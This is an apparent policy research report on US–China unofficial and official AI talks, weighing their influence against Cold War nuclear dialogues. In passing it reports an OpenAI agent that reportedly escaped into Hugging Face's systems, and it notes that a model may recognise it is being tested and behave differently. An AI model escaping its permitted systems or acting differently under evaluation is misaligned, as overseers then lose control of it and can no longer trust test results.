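Bessent may have been chosen because he was worried about attacks on banks, or because he was already negotiating with China on trade. According to Republic World, one source briefed on Beijing's approach told Reuters that China had proposed a dialogue led by Bessent and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister. That proposal could reflect concern about financial security or simply a preference for negotiators who already knew each other.

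#### What survives the test

Disputes over technology can restrict what official talks cover without preventing them, so the strongest version of the linkage explanation is wrong. In the weeks before the New York session, Washington accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the outputs, and threatened sanctions. Beijing accused the United States of following a Cold War playbook. The officials still met, with export controls off the agenda. The easing of some chip controls may have helped make the meeting possible, so linkage may still be part of the explanation.

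Leaders' calendars best explain when official meetings happen. The San Francisco summit led to the talks in Geneva, and the Beijing summit led to those in New York. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 officials had still not settled the participants or agenda for the new talks. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said they expected to meet before Xi's visit to Washington that month. Hass had pointed out that the presidents knew in May that they would meet again in September, which created an expectation of progress. Their calendars don't explain why they chose AI as a subject.

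The division of authority among agencies existed in both 2024 and 2026, so it cannot by itself explain why talks stopped and restarted. It may explain why the new talks began more than two months later than Bessent had expected. But officials might have worked to the September deadline even if one agency had been in charge of the subject, so the delay alone can't show whether divided authority was the cause.

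It is also impossible to separate the effect of fear of AI from that of the political risk of discussing it. Mythos made the danger more convincing to Trump's officials, which in turn made talks easier to defend to other Americans. The two effects would have been easier to tell apart if the administration had become worried but still faced the same opposition at home.

Hosts and funders could explain why the Brookings–CISS series kept meeting through two changes of American president, but they explain little about the governments.

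### Obstacles to unofficial meetings

Unofficial meetings have been easier to hold than official ones, but they are still difficult. Xiao writes that opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to meet directly have become increasingly limited. She says researchers should be able to join a technical discussion in good faith without fearing that it will make later travel or academic exchanges harder, and that they and their employers need protection from political, regulatory or reputational consequences. An engineer at an AI company may therefore have more reason to stay away than a retired general, which could help explain why foreign policy specialists outnumber scientists in these dialogues.

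Kwan Yee Ng, who leads work on international AI governance at Concordia AI, said in May 2026 that it was becoming harder to get senior Western figures to engage directly with China on AI. She thought a positive signal from the Trump–Xi summit could help. The Asia Society briefing also found that US officials, including those from CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international conferences that both attended.

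Track II also has critics inside government. Hass says he met scepticism about it both during and after his time in office, and admits that some rounds of the Brookings–CISS series seemed to make no progress. Kennedy told NPR that unofficial dialogues need some government support on both sides to work. Better official relations may therefore lead to more unofficial meetings too, so the gap would close more slowly.

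Xiao suggests getting around the travel problem by meeting online or in third countries, but researchers who meet in a third country can still be questioned at the border on their way home.

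## Have unofficial AI talks influenced the governments?

Unofficial talks probably helped produce one official result on AI, the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They may also have helped put AI on the agenda of the San Francisco summit in 2023. The main evidence that they influenced the two results of 2026, the incident channel and the understanding on military AI, is that experts had discussed similar ideas earlier. Most of the testimony comes from participants, who would like the talks to have mattered.

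### How an idea could reach a government

Outsiders probably have their best chance of influencing a government before it adopts a position, because officials must then defend it. Brookings says a strength of its dialogue with CISS was that it could explore new issues before either government had fully developed its views.

Participants can then brief the officials they know. According to the anonymous American who spoke to DefenseScoop, the aim is to make officials on both sides "comfortable" enough with a subject to recommend it to their leaders. On this account, a retired general needs to persuade only an adviser who is deciding whether AI is a safe subject for a summit, not the president. The same person suggested that Chinese intelligence officers who reported on the meetings might get the message to Beijing faster.

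A participant may also later join a government and bring ideas from the dialogues. But the best-known Americans in the AI dialogues, Shanahan, Kahl, Hass and Edelman, all joined after serving in government. They could bring official thinking to a meeting as easily as they could pass new ideas back to officials. Their contacts may also become less useful when the other party wins the White House. Kahl, who served under Biden, probably has fewer former colleagues among Trump's officials.

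Officials who have never met a participant can still read what the dialogue publishes. When Hass and Kahl described the series for Brookings in April 2024, they planned to release its glossary in instalments to add to public knowledge. Such influence is perhaps the hardest to trace, because a civil servant can borrow a definition without telling anyone.

Governments sometimes use unofficial channels themselves. After China cut off military talks in 2022, Biden's officials used Track II meetings to float ideas about the level at which the talks might resume and what they might cover. Sarah Beran, who was a National Security Council official at the time, told NPR that the administration then negotiated on these ideas through formal channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks at their November 2023 summit. Beran's example is not about AI, but it is good evidence of influence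 because an official who was involved describes what the government tried out, where it did so and what happened next. When she gave this account, she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs Track II dialogues.

### What would count as evidence

Four tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

- **Timing.** The idea should appear in unofficial talks before either government adopts it. This is the easiest test to pass, because experts discuss a great many ideas.
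- **Wording.** The official text should resemble what the experts wrote, preferably in some unusual phrase or detail. Common phrases prove little, since both groups may have taken them from an older document.
- **A carrier.** Someone should have taken the idea from the meeting to an official who could use it.
- **Acknowledgement.** Officials who made the decision should say that the unofficial talks helped. A participant's word is weaker evidence, even if that participant used to be an official.

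None of these tests can show what would have happened without the dialogue. An official who heard an idea from a participant might have made the same decision anyway.

| Official step | Did experts discuss it first? | Does the wording match? | Is there a known carrier? | Who credits whom? | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to open talks (2023) | Yes | Nothing distinctive to compare | Not for the 2023 decision | An anonymous participant credits Track II | Possible |
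| Nuclear statement (2024) | Before the joint statement, but not before US policy | Closely, but also matches older US policy | Possible carriers, no documented handover | Shanahan, a participant, credits Track II | Probable, mainly on China |
| Incident channel (2026) | Yes, in general terms | No | None identified | Bessent credits Trump for the dialogue | Unproven |
| Military AI understanding (2026) | Yes, in general terms | No agreed text to compare | None identified | Bessent credits Trump and Xi | Unproven |

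### The 2023 decision to open official talks

Brookings and CISS had been discussing AI for four years when Biden and Xi committed their governments to do the same, so their talks began early enough to have influenced that commitment. But a non-specialist could also have suggested that two rivals discuss a dangerous technology, and the leaders' brief commitment contained no distinctive wording that could be traced to the experts.

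The anonymous participant in the Thailand series made the boldest claim, telling DefenseScoop that without Track II dialogues, AI "probably wouldn't have been one of the seven things" on the summit's list of results. The participant argued that the subject was so complicated that someone had to "set the table" for officials first.

That account of how a summit agenda takes shape is believable, but it comes from an outsider, since the speaker had joined the dialogue after retiring from government. DefenseScoop describes meetings with Pentagon officials around the Thailand round of May 2024, six months after the summit. Those meetings make it more likely that there were similar briefings in 2023, but they can't show who put AI on the summit agenda.

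The governments also had other reasons to choose AI as a topic. Chatbots had made it a major political issue within a year, and both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety two weeks before the summit. Officials looking for something the two presidents could agree on would have needed little encouragement from the unofficial dialogues to settle on it.

The Geneva meeting also counts against any claim that the unofficial talks had a large influence. Brookings and CISS had completed nine rounds by then, yet Singer, who convenes Track II talks, writes that the two governments "expected to have different conversations about AI". The experts had concentrated on weapons, while the officials in Geneva discussed wider risks and argued about chips, so the unofficial talks may not have prepared the officials for that meeting. The talks may have made officials more willing to meet,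 but they did not give the two governments a common agenda.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The case for influence is better on nuclear weapons. In April 2024, seven months before Biden and Xi met in Lima, Hass and Kahl reported in their Brookings article that the American and Chinese experts had reached a common understanding that humans must "maintain control over" any final decision on nuclear use and take responsibility for it. The leaders' statement, as the White House announced it, used much the same language about human control but left out responsibility.

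However, the American government had used that language first. In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in decisions on using nuclear weapons. Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief at the time. The phrase could therefore have reached the Lima statement from American policy, either through the unofficial dialogue or directly.

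For this reason, it makes more sense to look for influence on Beijing than on Washington. The United States already supported the principle, and what changed in Lima was that Xi agreed to state it jointly with an American president. Chinese experts with close ties to the state had accepted the same principle months earlier, in a setting where doing so committed nobody. They could have told officials in Beijing what the Americans meant by human control and which Chinese systems it would not affect. Nobody has documented such a conversation, but these dialogues are meant to lead to conversations of that kind.

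Shanahan goes much further, telling NPR that the agreement was "only possible" because of years of quiet Track II talks on the subject. As a participant in talks on military AI, he was in a good position to know what the experts had discussed and how Chinese views had changed. But his claim also implies that Xi would not have agreed without the talks, and Shanahan was less well placed to know Xi's reasons.

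Official contacts may also explain the statement. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May and Beijing in August, and Biden, near the end of his term, had little time left to reach an understanding with Xi. The principle was also easy for both leaders to accept, since neither was likely to want a machine to launch a nuclear war without his approval. Unofficial talks probably made the statement easier for China to accept, but the two leaders could well have agreed to it without them.

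### The 2026 incident channel

Experts were discussing a line for AI incidents well before Bessent proposed one in New York. In 2024, Hass and Kahl asked what channels the governments should use to explain themselves when deepfake videos from one country spread in the other. Xiao Qian called for emergency contact points shortly before the New York meeting. Outside the dialogues, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, had its own project on CATALINK, a communications system for preventing conflict.

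So officials could have found the idea in several places, including any history of the Cold War, which makes the timing test almost worthless in this case. A shared distinctive detail would have been more informative, but Bessent's threshold for a warning was narrower than Xiao's, and the texts the governments published after Xi's visit contain neither threshold.

No participant is known to have taken the proposal to Bessent. He gave a speech about the dialogue at a National Committee gala on 10 November, so he was clearly on good terms with one of the main hosts of unofficial talks, but by then the presidents had already agreed to the channel. In the speech, he said Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A cabinet secretary would probably credit the president in any case, so this does little to rule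 out other influences.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that American officials had announced plans for the line before Trump and Xi met at the summit. So somebody in the American government had already worked on it and could have consulted outside experts, though there is no evidence of whom.

#### The Chinese cargo ship

Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) suggests that the channel instead originated in an incident that CNN, citing four sources, reported on 18 September. In the spring, during the American conflict with Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to examine information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last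 moment, a senior analyst reread the report and found the intelligence unsound, and the military called off the operation.

The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed not to know about the incident. The commentary bases its argument on timing. CNN published its story two days before the New York talks, and the governments announced the channel six days after them. The commentary acknowledges that neither government has connected the two events.

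American officials may have known about the near miss, and could have been worried by it, months before the public heard about it. But a warning line would have helped only if Washington had been willing to ask Beijing about the cargo or admit its own mistake. Other events that year were equally good reasons for a channel, including the release of Mythos and the OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped into Hugging Face's systems. Any of these could have prompted the proposal without an unofficial dialogue. The experts may have made the idea more familiar, but there is no good evidence that they caused the governments to adopt it.

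### The 2026 understanding on military AI

The Brookings and CISS teams had agreed on "appropriate human oversight or control" of AI-enabled weapons by April 2024, more than two years before Bessent announced the presidents' understanding. But the idea was older than the teams' agreement, as a Pentagon directive has required since 2012 that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons.

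The wording test does not work here because the governments have not published an agreed text. Bessent used the word "involved" and at times limited the rule to major operations, a limit that the experts' formula doesn't contain. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the understanding also included "other safeguards", but the article does not identify them. If they include testing standards or procedures from one of the dialogues, the case for influence would be much stronger.

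There is also no public sign that anyone passed the Track II work on military AI to the officials behind the understanding. The US Treasury secretary announced the understanding, but the former officials who did the Track II work mostly knew people at the Pentagon and the State Department. Someone may have passed their work on through the White House.

Unofficial talks may have contributed indirectly to the Shenzhen understanding, if they helped to produce the Lima statement and that statement made it easier for Trump and Xi to discuss other weapons. Both steps are uncertain, and so far only American officials have described the understanding, so it is too early to give the experts credit for it.

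### What the participants claim, and why

Some participants claim less influence than others. Hass and Edelman, speaking in July 2026 after seven years in the Brookings series, did not take credit for any particular agreement. Edelman hoped the dialogue would "inform or educate or provide new ideas" to governments. Hass said its progress had been "very jagged", with unproductive meetings followed by sudden improvements, and expected official talks to develop in the same way. Hass and Kahl were similarly careful in 2024, writing that Track I and Track II could inform one another.

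Tsinghua's participants have also raised the question. In May 2026, Xiao hosted two Chinese scholars and a researcher from the technology company Alibaba on a podcast that included a segment called "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?". The introduction, published in Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), suggests that keeping channels open "may itself become an important form of risk mitigation". If so, a dialogue could be useful even if no government adopted any of its ideas. That view is reasonable, but it makes it very hard to show that a dialogue has failed.

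The participants in the Thailand series make the larger claims, saying that they helped bring about the 2023 decision and the nuclear statement, and changed what the Chinese participants were willing to discuss. The anonymous American told DefenseScoop that the exercise about the accidental killing of a pilot was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who realised that general principles would not be enough. The speaker was there and may well be right, but changing a Chinese expert's mind is only a first step towards influencing the Chinese government.

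All of them have an interest in the answer. Brookings and CISS need funders and senior guests, who are easier to attract if the meetings appear to matter. Shanahan said that he had plenty to do without Track II, so he may not need it professionally, but he has given it several years and presumably hopes they were not wasted. Their accounts are still worth considering, since hardly anyone else saw the meetings, but their interest is a reason to want confirmation from the officials they believe they influenced.

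### The sceptics' case and Edelman's reply

Sceptics can argue that the participants only repeat what their governments already think. Both principles on human control resemble earlier US policy, which gives this argument some support on the American side. Chinese experts have held coordination sessions before meetings with Americans.

But not everything they say sounds scripted by a ministry. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant, whom DefenseScoop's source called an official, proposed a "75% safety level". When the Americans objected to a 25 percent risk of an accident, he asked whether that meant "One dead American?". The source thought he might have been joking.

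Repeating official positions can also be useful. Shanahan recalled that the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until they put their definitions in writing. A Chinese expert who accurately explains the official definition may not be offering a new idea, but an American official would still want to know the definition.

A more serious objection is lack of access, since scholars can offer Beijing an idea for years without getting approval from its leaders. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told NPR that Track II could buy time and prepare for official contacts, but could not make up for missing political leadership. In October 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings also stressed the value of a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily.

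Unofficial meetings can also make the governments seem closer to agreement than they are. The Brookings teams spent years working on terms and principles, but their governments still arrived in Geneva with different agendas. Someone who had read only the experts' list of shared understandings might have expected the session to go much better.

Edelman answered the general scepticism Hass had met in Washington, and largely conceded the point about access. He did not think a Track II dialogue could "ever claim it has more access than a Track I". He thought it should contribute better ideas than busy officials would otherwise have. He compared it to a United Nations group of cybersecurity experts he had been involved in, whose conclusions governments could adopt in part or ignore.

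This is a good defence of holding the meetings, but it doesn't show that they have worked. Access still matters, because a better idea can't affect policy unless someone in government hears it. Edelman's point about deniability also makes the evidence harder to interpret. An official who adopts an idea from Track II may prefer to present it as the government's own, particularly if it came up in a conversation with Chinese experts. The fact that officials don't credit the talks is only weak evidence against influence, though it doesn't make the participants' claims any stronger.

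The rival explanation is that leaders and events produced all four steps. It accounts well for their timing, since each came at or just before a meeting between the presidents, and the alarm over Mythos helps explain why AI returned to the agenda in 2026. It explains less about where the content came from. In Beran's account of the military talks, officials tried out the details in Track II and the presidents then made the decision, which shows that both explanations can be true.

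Unofficial talks' influence on the governments would be easier to judge if official texts were more detailed. The Thailand group, for example, was working on standards for investigating accidents with AI-enabled weapons, so that each country could trust the other to fix a faulty system before returning it to service. If the two governments agreed to such a rule, the similarity would be much harder to attribute to coincidence than a shared general promise of human control.

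## What did unofficial nuclear dialogues lead to?

In 1957, Soviet and American scientists began meeting to discuss nuclear weapons. Their meetings probably influenced a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and may have helped with a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. American and Chinese experts held 22 meetings on nuclear strategy between 2004 and 2019. They came to understand each other's policies much better, but Beijing never agreed to the lasting official dialogue that the Americans wanted.

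### Pugwash and the Soviet Union

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. They came as individuals, not as government representatives, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018). A smaller Soviet–American study group grew out of the 1960 conference in Moscow. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side from 1962 until it ended in 1975.

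#### The 1963 test ban

The best-documented Pugwash proposal concerned underground tests. Seismic stations could detect an underground explosion but could not always tell it from an earthquake, and Moscow resisted foreign inspections. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at Pugwash proposed a large network of automatic stations with sealed recorders, or "black boxes". An international authority would collect the recorders and analyse the data.

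By 19 December the Soviet Union had proposed placing three such boxes on its territory, according to Hansard (1962), the record of the British Parliament. Joseph Godber, a British minister, replied that unmanned stations could not identify every tremor, so some inspections would still be necessary. The United States also saw the boxes as a supplement to inspections. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) hoped that Khrushchev's suggestions would help "in starting us down the road to an agreement". But the Soviet Union would accept only three inspections a year, while the United States lowered its demand from at least ten to seven and went no lower, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

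The black boxes, an unusual technical idea, went from six scientists to the Soviet negotiating position in about three months. That is better evidence of influence than anyone has produced for the AI incident channel. However, the treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, so it did not need the black boxes and did not include them.

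Pugwash may still have helped in less visible ways. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) summarises a study that quotes people closely involved in the negotiations giving the conferences direct credit. But the Pugwash scientists were contributing to a negotiation that their leaders had started. In 1958 Dwight Eisenhower, Harold Macmillan and Nikita Khrushchev sponsored an official conference of experts in Geneva on how to detect nuclear tests, according to the National Security Archive.

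#### The 1972 treaty on missile defences

The case that unofficial dialogues had influence is stronger for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists believed that such defences would make both countries less safe, because each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, since its defences could cope more easily with a weakened enemy's retaliation.

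According to von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, the Americans made this argument to senior Soviet scientists in 1964 and proposed a treaty. The governments opened formal talks on limiting strategic weapons five years later. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, which relies largely on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, found strong evidence that the Americans changed some Soviet scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings.

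It is harder to show that those scientists changed their leaders' minds. They had connections to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, but there is very little evidence that they appealed to him directly. American officials could also have made the argument to Soviet leaders. Those leaders wanted an arms control success, and their advisers may have already concluded that missile defences would not work, in which case they would have lost little by giving them up.

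Rani thinks it about equally likely that the leaders would have agreed anyway and that the scientists' advice was crucial. She still counts the treaty as a big win for Track II, which seems generous given those odds. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, is more confident and credits the Americans in Pugwash and the Doty group with a "radical change" in Moscow's position. Kraft and colleagues are more cautious, partly because many of the relevant records are still classified. They think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly.

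Officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs", according to *Unarmed Forces*, a Physics Today review of Evangelista's book.

### The American and Chinese nuclear dialogues

The American and Chinese experts had closer ties to their governments. Their main dialogue, in Beijing, began with 29 participants in April 2004 and had about 85 by November 2013. A retired four-star officer led the American team, which came to include officials from the Defense, State and Energy departments. From 2009 the Chinese side included officers from the Second Artillery, the force that operated China's nuclear missiles. They sat in the back row at first and later gave presentations.

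A second series, held in Hawaii, had somewhat less senior participants and, in Wheeler's view, more open discussion. Wheeler counted fifteen rounds across the two series by September 2014, eight in Beijing and seven in Hawaii. Each series had eleven rounds in total, according to Roberts (2020) in *Taking Stock*, a collection of American and Chinese assessments.

#### What the experts learned

The early meetings were not very productive. Chinese experts often recited official complaints, and the two sides used the same words differently. Santoro recalls in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022) that Chinese participants avoided the word "deterrence" because to them it suggested blackmail. Americans used "strategic stability" to mean the absence of pressures towards nuclear crises and arms races, while the Chinese applied it to foreign policy as a whole.

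Working on definitions made the discussions more useful and may have influenced official diplomacy. In 2008 a related group of American and Chinese scientists published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms. Chinese participants later told Americans that work on this glossary, and on definitions in the Pentagon-funded meetings, had made Beijing willing to lead the five recognised nuclear powers in drafting an official glossary. This is direct testimony of influence, but it comes from people who took part.

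The Americans also learned why their reassurances about missile defence had failed. Washington kept telling Beijing that American defences were too limited to stop a large Chinese attack. But China's strategy relied on retaliating with the few missiles that survived an American first strike, and even limited defences might stop those. The Chinese learned that America's refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first did not mean it planned to do so.

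Neither government did much with this knowledge. Roberts, who took part in most of the meetings, writes that the United States did not adapt its assurances to what it had learned about missile defence. By 2009 the experts had also collected a long list of mutual misperceptions, but leaders seemed uninterested in correcting them. Wheeler judged the dialogues' contribution to American understanding of China's nuclear intentions "modest and slow", but still recommended continuing them.

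#### Why the series ended

The two sides disagree about what went wrong. Yao Yunzhu, the retired Chinese major general, writes in Roberts' collection that the decline began when the Trump administration took office in 2017. China postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting because the United States had sanctioned a Chinese military department and its head. Chinese participants also had trouble getting visas, and officials harassed several of them at American airports.

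Roberts thinks the dialogue had begun to lose momentum years earlier. He cites the falling Chinese attendance and the Pentagon's concern that new meetings were producing fewer insights. Washington had also threatened to stop the semi-official meetings if Beijing kept using them in place of official ones. It eventually stopped them, but this did not bring about the official dialogue.

Santoro agrees with the American officials that unofficial talks should lead to official ones, and thinks reviving them without that goal would be almost pointless. Chinese participants argued that the Americans were abandoning a useful dialogue over an unrealistic demand. The Chinese argument looks better in hindsight, at least for the first few years. Washington gave up a regular source of information about China's nuclear thinking just as evidence emerged that China was rapidly expanding its arsenal.

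### The official talks that did not last

The governments tried several times to start their own nuclear dialogue. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed on one in 1997, but China was then reluctant. George W. Bush proposed talks between the two countries' nuclear commanders in 2006, and in April 2008 officials from the two defence ministries held a seminar at the Pentagon. They agreed on a second session, but China postponed it later that year because of an American arms sale to Taiwan.

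The Obama administration then invited Beijing to regular talks on strategic stability. According to Roberts, China's experts appear to have unanimously advised their leaders to accept, but the Communist Party refused. The unofficial dialogues had therefore helped to create a group of Chinese experts who favoured official talks but could not persuade their leaders.

American and Chinese arms control officials held the next official session in Washington on 6 November 2023. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it was suspending discussion of another round, and again blamed arms sales to Taiwan. The talks do not appear to have resumed by early December 2026, despite the promise of a nuclear dialogue in the Shenzhen declaration.

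Santoro wrote before those talks that questions about the unofficial dialogues' real impact were "unanswered and most certainly unanswerable". The November 2023 session does little to answer them, because it took place more than four years after the last meeting in Hawaii and nobody has produced evidence connecting the two.

### Why the results differed

Several conditions favoured the Soviet–American talks. The last column of the table compares them with AI.

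| Condition | US–Soviet nuclear talks | US–China nuclear talks | US–China AI talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | Moscow behind in 1963, near parity by 1972 | Chinese arsenal far smaller | Close competition, hard to measure |
| Checking compliance | Banned tests and missile sites detectable from outside | China relied partly on secrecy | Data centres visible, software mostly hidden |
| Leaders' interest | Both sides wanted agreements | Beijing resisted a lasting official dialogue | Both presidents endorsed talks in 2026 |
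| Other contact between experts | Almost none in 1957 | Extensive until about 2017 | Extensive in research, but becoming harder |
| Control of the technology | Governments | Governments | Mostly companies |

Parity mattered more for some agreements than for others. The Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States in 1963 and still signed the test ban, which did not limit the size of anyone's arsenal. Limits on the weapons themselves are harder for the weaker side to accept. Chinese experts argued that the United States and Russia should reduce their much larger arsenals first, and that secrecy helped protect China's small force.

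Leaders' interest best explains the difference. Both sets of experts changed how some of their counterparts thought, but Brezhnev wanted an agreement and China's leaders did not even want a regular meeting. Money probably mattered much less. The American Pugwash group usually spent about $25,000 a year in the early 1960s, or roughly $200,000 in 2019 prices, by Karnofsky's figures. The Pentagon spent about $330,000 a year on average on the Chinese dialogues.

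The comparison is not entirely fair to the Chinese series, because the missile defence treaty is perhaps Pugwash's most famous success and most unofficial dialogues never have such a success. Two cases are also too few to show which condition was decisive.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Trump and Xi have both endorsed official talks on AI, a condition the Chinese nuclear dialogues lacked, so the experts no longer have to persuade Beijing to begin. Beijing was evidently already willing to treat the two subjects separately in 2024. That August, only six weeks after suspending the nuclear talks in a dispute over Taiwan, it agreed to a second round of AI talks, which never took place.

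The official record on AI is still very short, with sessions in 2024 and 2026. The two governments also tried nuclear talks, holding sessions in 2008 and 2023, and both attempts ended in a dispute over Taiwan. One more session in New York does not show that the AI talks are any more secure.

China also has less reason for secrecy about commercial AI than about missiles. Several Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download. Military AI is probably closer to the nuclear case, because openness could expose weaknesses.

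#### Counting and testing

The 1972 treaty limited large, fixed installations that satellites could photograph. Satellites can also find data centres, but the images don't show which model is running inside or whether someone has copied it elsewhere. Even an exact count of models would reveal little about what they could do.

Another Cold War experiment offers a more useful comparison. In the late 1980s, the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how to measure the size of underground explosions. Physicists from both countries proposed that each government set off a nuclear test and let American and Soviet teams measure it with both competing methods. The governments did this in 1988 and found that seismic monitoring worked, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. They later ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground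 tests.

American and Chinese teams could similarly test the same AI model and compare their results. Starting with a model that anyone can download would avoid exposing a company's secrets. But an AI model, unlike an explosion, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A developer can also modify a model after the test, so the results would soon be out of date. The missile defence treaty came eight years after the scientists' conversations of 1964, and newer AI models overtake frontier models much faster than that.

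#### Companies at the table

The governments that signed the nuclear treaties owned the weapons and could order their armed forces to comply. Washington and Beijing would have to carry out most commitments on frontier AI through laws, contracts or pressure on companies, so a commitment could fail even if both governments meant to keep it.

Private ownership also gives unofficial AI talks an advantage that Pugwash never had. A physicist who came to believe that missile defences were dangerous could only try to persuade a government. An AI company that learned of a better safety test at a Track II meeting could adopt it without waiting for a treaty, if the people it sent had the authority to change how it tested its models.

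## What does the gap say about the chances of a formal agreement?

The gap is weak evidence about whether the United States and China will reach a formal agreement on AI. The record of official talks is better evidence, though it is mixed. The two governments failed to hold a second session after August 2024, which makes an agreement seem less likely, but they restarted official talks in 2026. In early December 2026, a shared text on incident warnings or human control looked possible within a year or so, but a binding treaty did not.

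### Four readings of the gap

The most pessimistic reading is that the governments don't want an agreement. By June 2026 scholars and former officials had held at least 14 rounds of talks on AI alone, so the two countries had people to send and plenty to discuss. On this view, the governments lacked the will to commit to anything. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, a commentary from August 2024, comes close to this view. It predicts that both countries will "continue to pay lip service to dialogue", partly because each wants the rest of the world to see it talking. If the governments are unwilling, official sessions can be expected to produce general statements and then lapse, with neither government giving up anything to keep them going.

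The same commentary also argues, much more hopefully, that unofficial talks are "helpful, and often necessary" groundwork for official agreements. A president can approve every nuclear launch but not every use of a drone, so a rule on autonomous weapons would depend on how each army carried it out. Experts can work out those details before negotiators meet. Participants in the Brookings–CISS dialogue have similar hopes for their own work. If they are right, official agreements should follow the experts' work after a few years, resemble it in detail, and come first on the subjects the experts know best.

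In Project Syndicate's main example, however, the leaders' political agreement came first. Biden raised the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, with Xi in 2023, and unofficial talks and police co-operation then helped to produce results. Xi still listed counternarcotics among the successes of the relationship when he met Trump in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's readout. Unofficial talks may therefore be most useful for working out the details after leaders have made a decision.

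Unofficial talks may also substitute for official ones. A government that learns the other side's thinking from scholars gets some of the benefit of negotiating without the political risk, and may feel less pressure to send its own officials. American officials suspected Beijing of using the nuclear dialogues this way and eventually stopped the semi-official meetings. The nearest argument about AI is a Project Syndicate commentary's claim that "much more" is possible through unofficial channels than through official ones, but the commentary presents this as an opportunity, not as a way for governments to escape pressure. If unofficial talks relieve that pressure, governments should become more interested in official talks when the unofficial ones stop.

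Finally, the gap may be very weak evidence about the chances of an agreement. Unofficial meetings are cheaper and easier to arrange, and they outnumber official ones on most subjects, so a gap on AI would be expected whether or not an agreement was coming. This reading has no obvious advocates, perhaps because people who write about unofficial dialogues tend to think the dialogues matter. If it is right, similar gaps should appear before both successes and failures. The nuclear precedents include one success and one failure. American scientists proposed limits on missile defences to their Soviet counterparts five years before the governments opened formal talks, and a treaty followed. American and Chinese experts held 22 meetings on nuclear issues, but Beijing never accepted a lasting official dialogue.

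### How much should the gap change a forecast?

A small calculation helps compare the gap with other evidence. Its figures are illustrative because there are too few comparable cases to estimate them.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 pairs of rival governments eventually reach an agreement. Without any other information, the chance for each pair is 30 percent. Suppose also that unofficial talks far outnumber official ones in 80 percent of the pairs that reach an agreement and in 90 percent of those that do not. This gap then appears in 240 pairs that reach an agreement and 630 that do not. Of these 870 pairs, 240 reach an agreement, or about 28 percent, so learning about the gap lowers the chance by only about two points.

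Now suppose the governments agree to hold a session but never hold it. This might happen in 20 percent of the cases that end in a formal agreement and 60 percent of the others, which makes 60 pairs that reach a formal agreement and 420 that don't. The chance of a formal agreement falls to 60 in 480, or about 13 percent.

| Evidence | Pairs that reach agreement | Pairs that do not | Chance of agreement |
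|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Unofficial talks far outnumber official ones | 240 | 630 | About 28% |
| An agreed session lapses | 60 | 420 | About 13% |

Bayes' rule gives the new chance of an agreement as *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), where *p* is the starting chance, *a* is how often the evidence appears in cases that end in agreement, and *b* is how often it appears in the others. For a given *p*, the result depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. For the gap, the ratio is 8 to 9, so the evidence appears almost as often in cases that end in agreement as in the others. For the lapse, the ratio is 1 to 3.

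That difference makes sense, because foundations and institutes can keep an unofficial series going whatever the governments want. A fifteenth round would mostly show that its hosts were still interested. An official session, however, can lapse only after the governments have said they will hold it. They then have a reason to turn up if they want an agreement, but not if they agreed to meet only for appearances.

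Someone who thinks the gap proves unwillingness would have to dispute the first pair of figures. If only 30 percent of the cases that ended in agreement had a gap beforehand, instead of 80 percent, the chance of a formal agreement would fall to about 13 percent, as it does for the lapse. That would mean governments on their way to an agreement usually hold official talks about as often as their scholars meet. The five years before the missile defence talks are evidence against this, though they are only one case.

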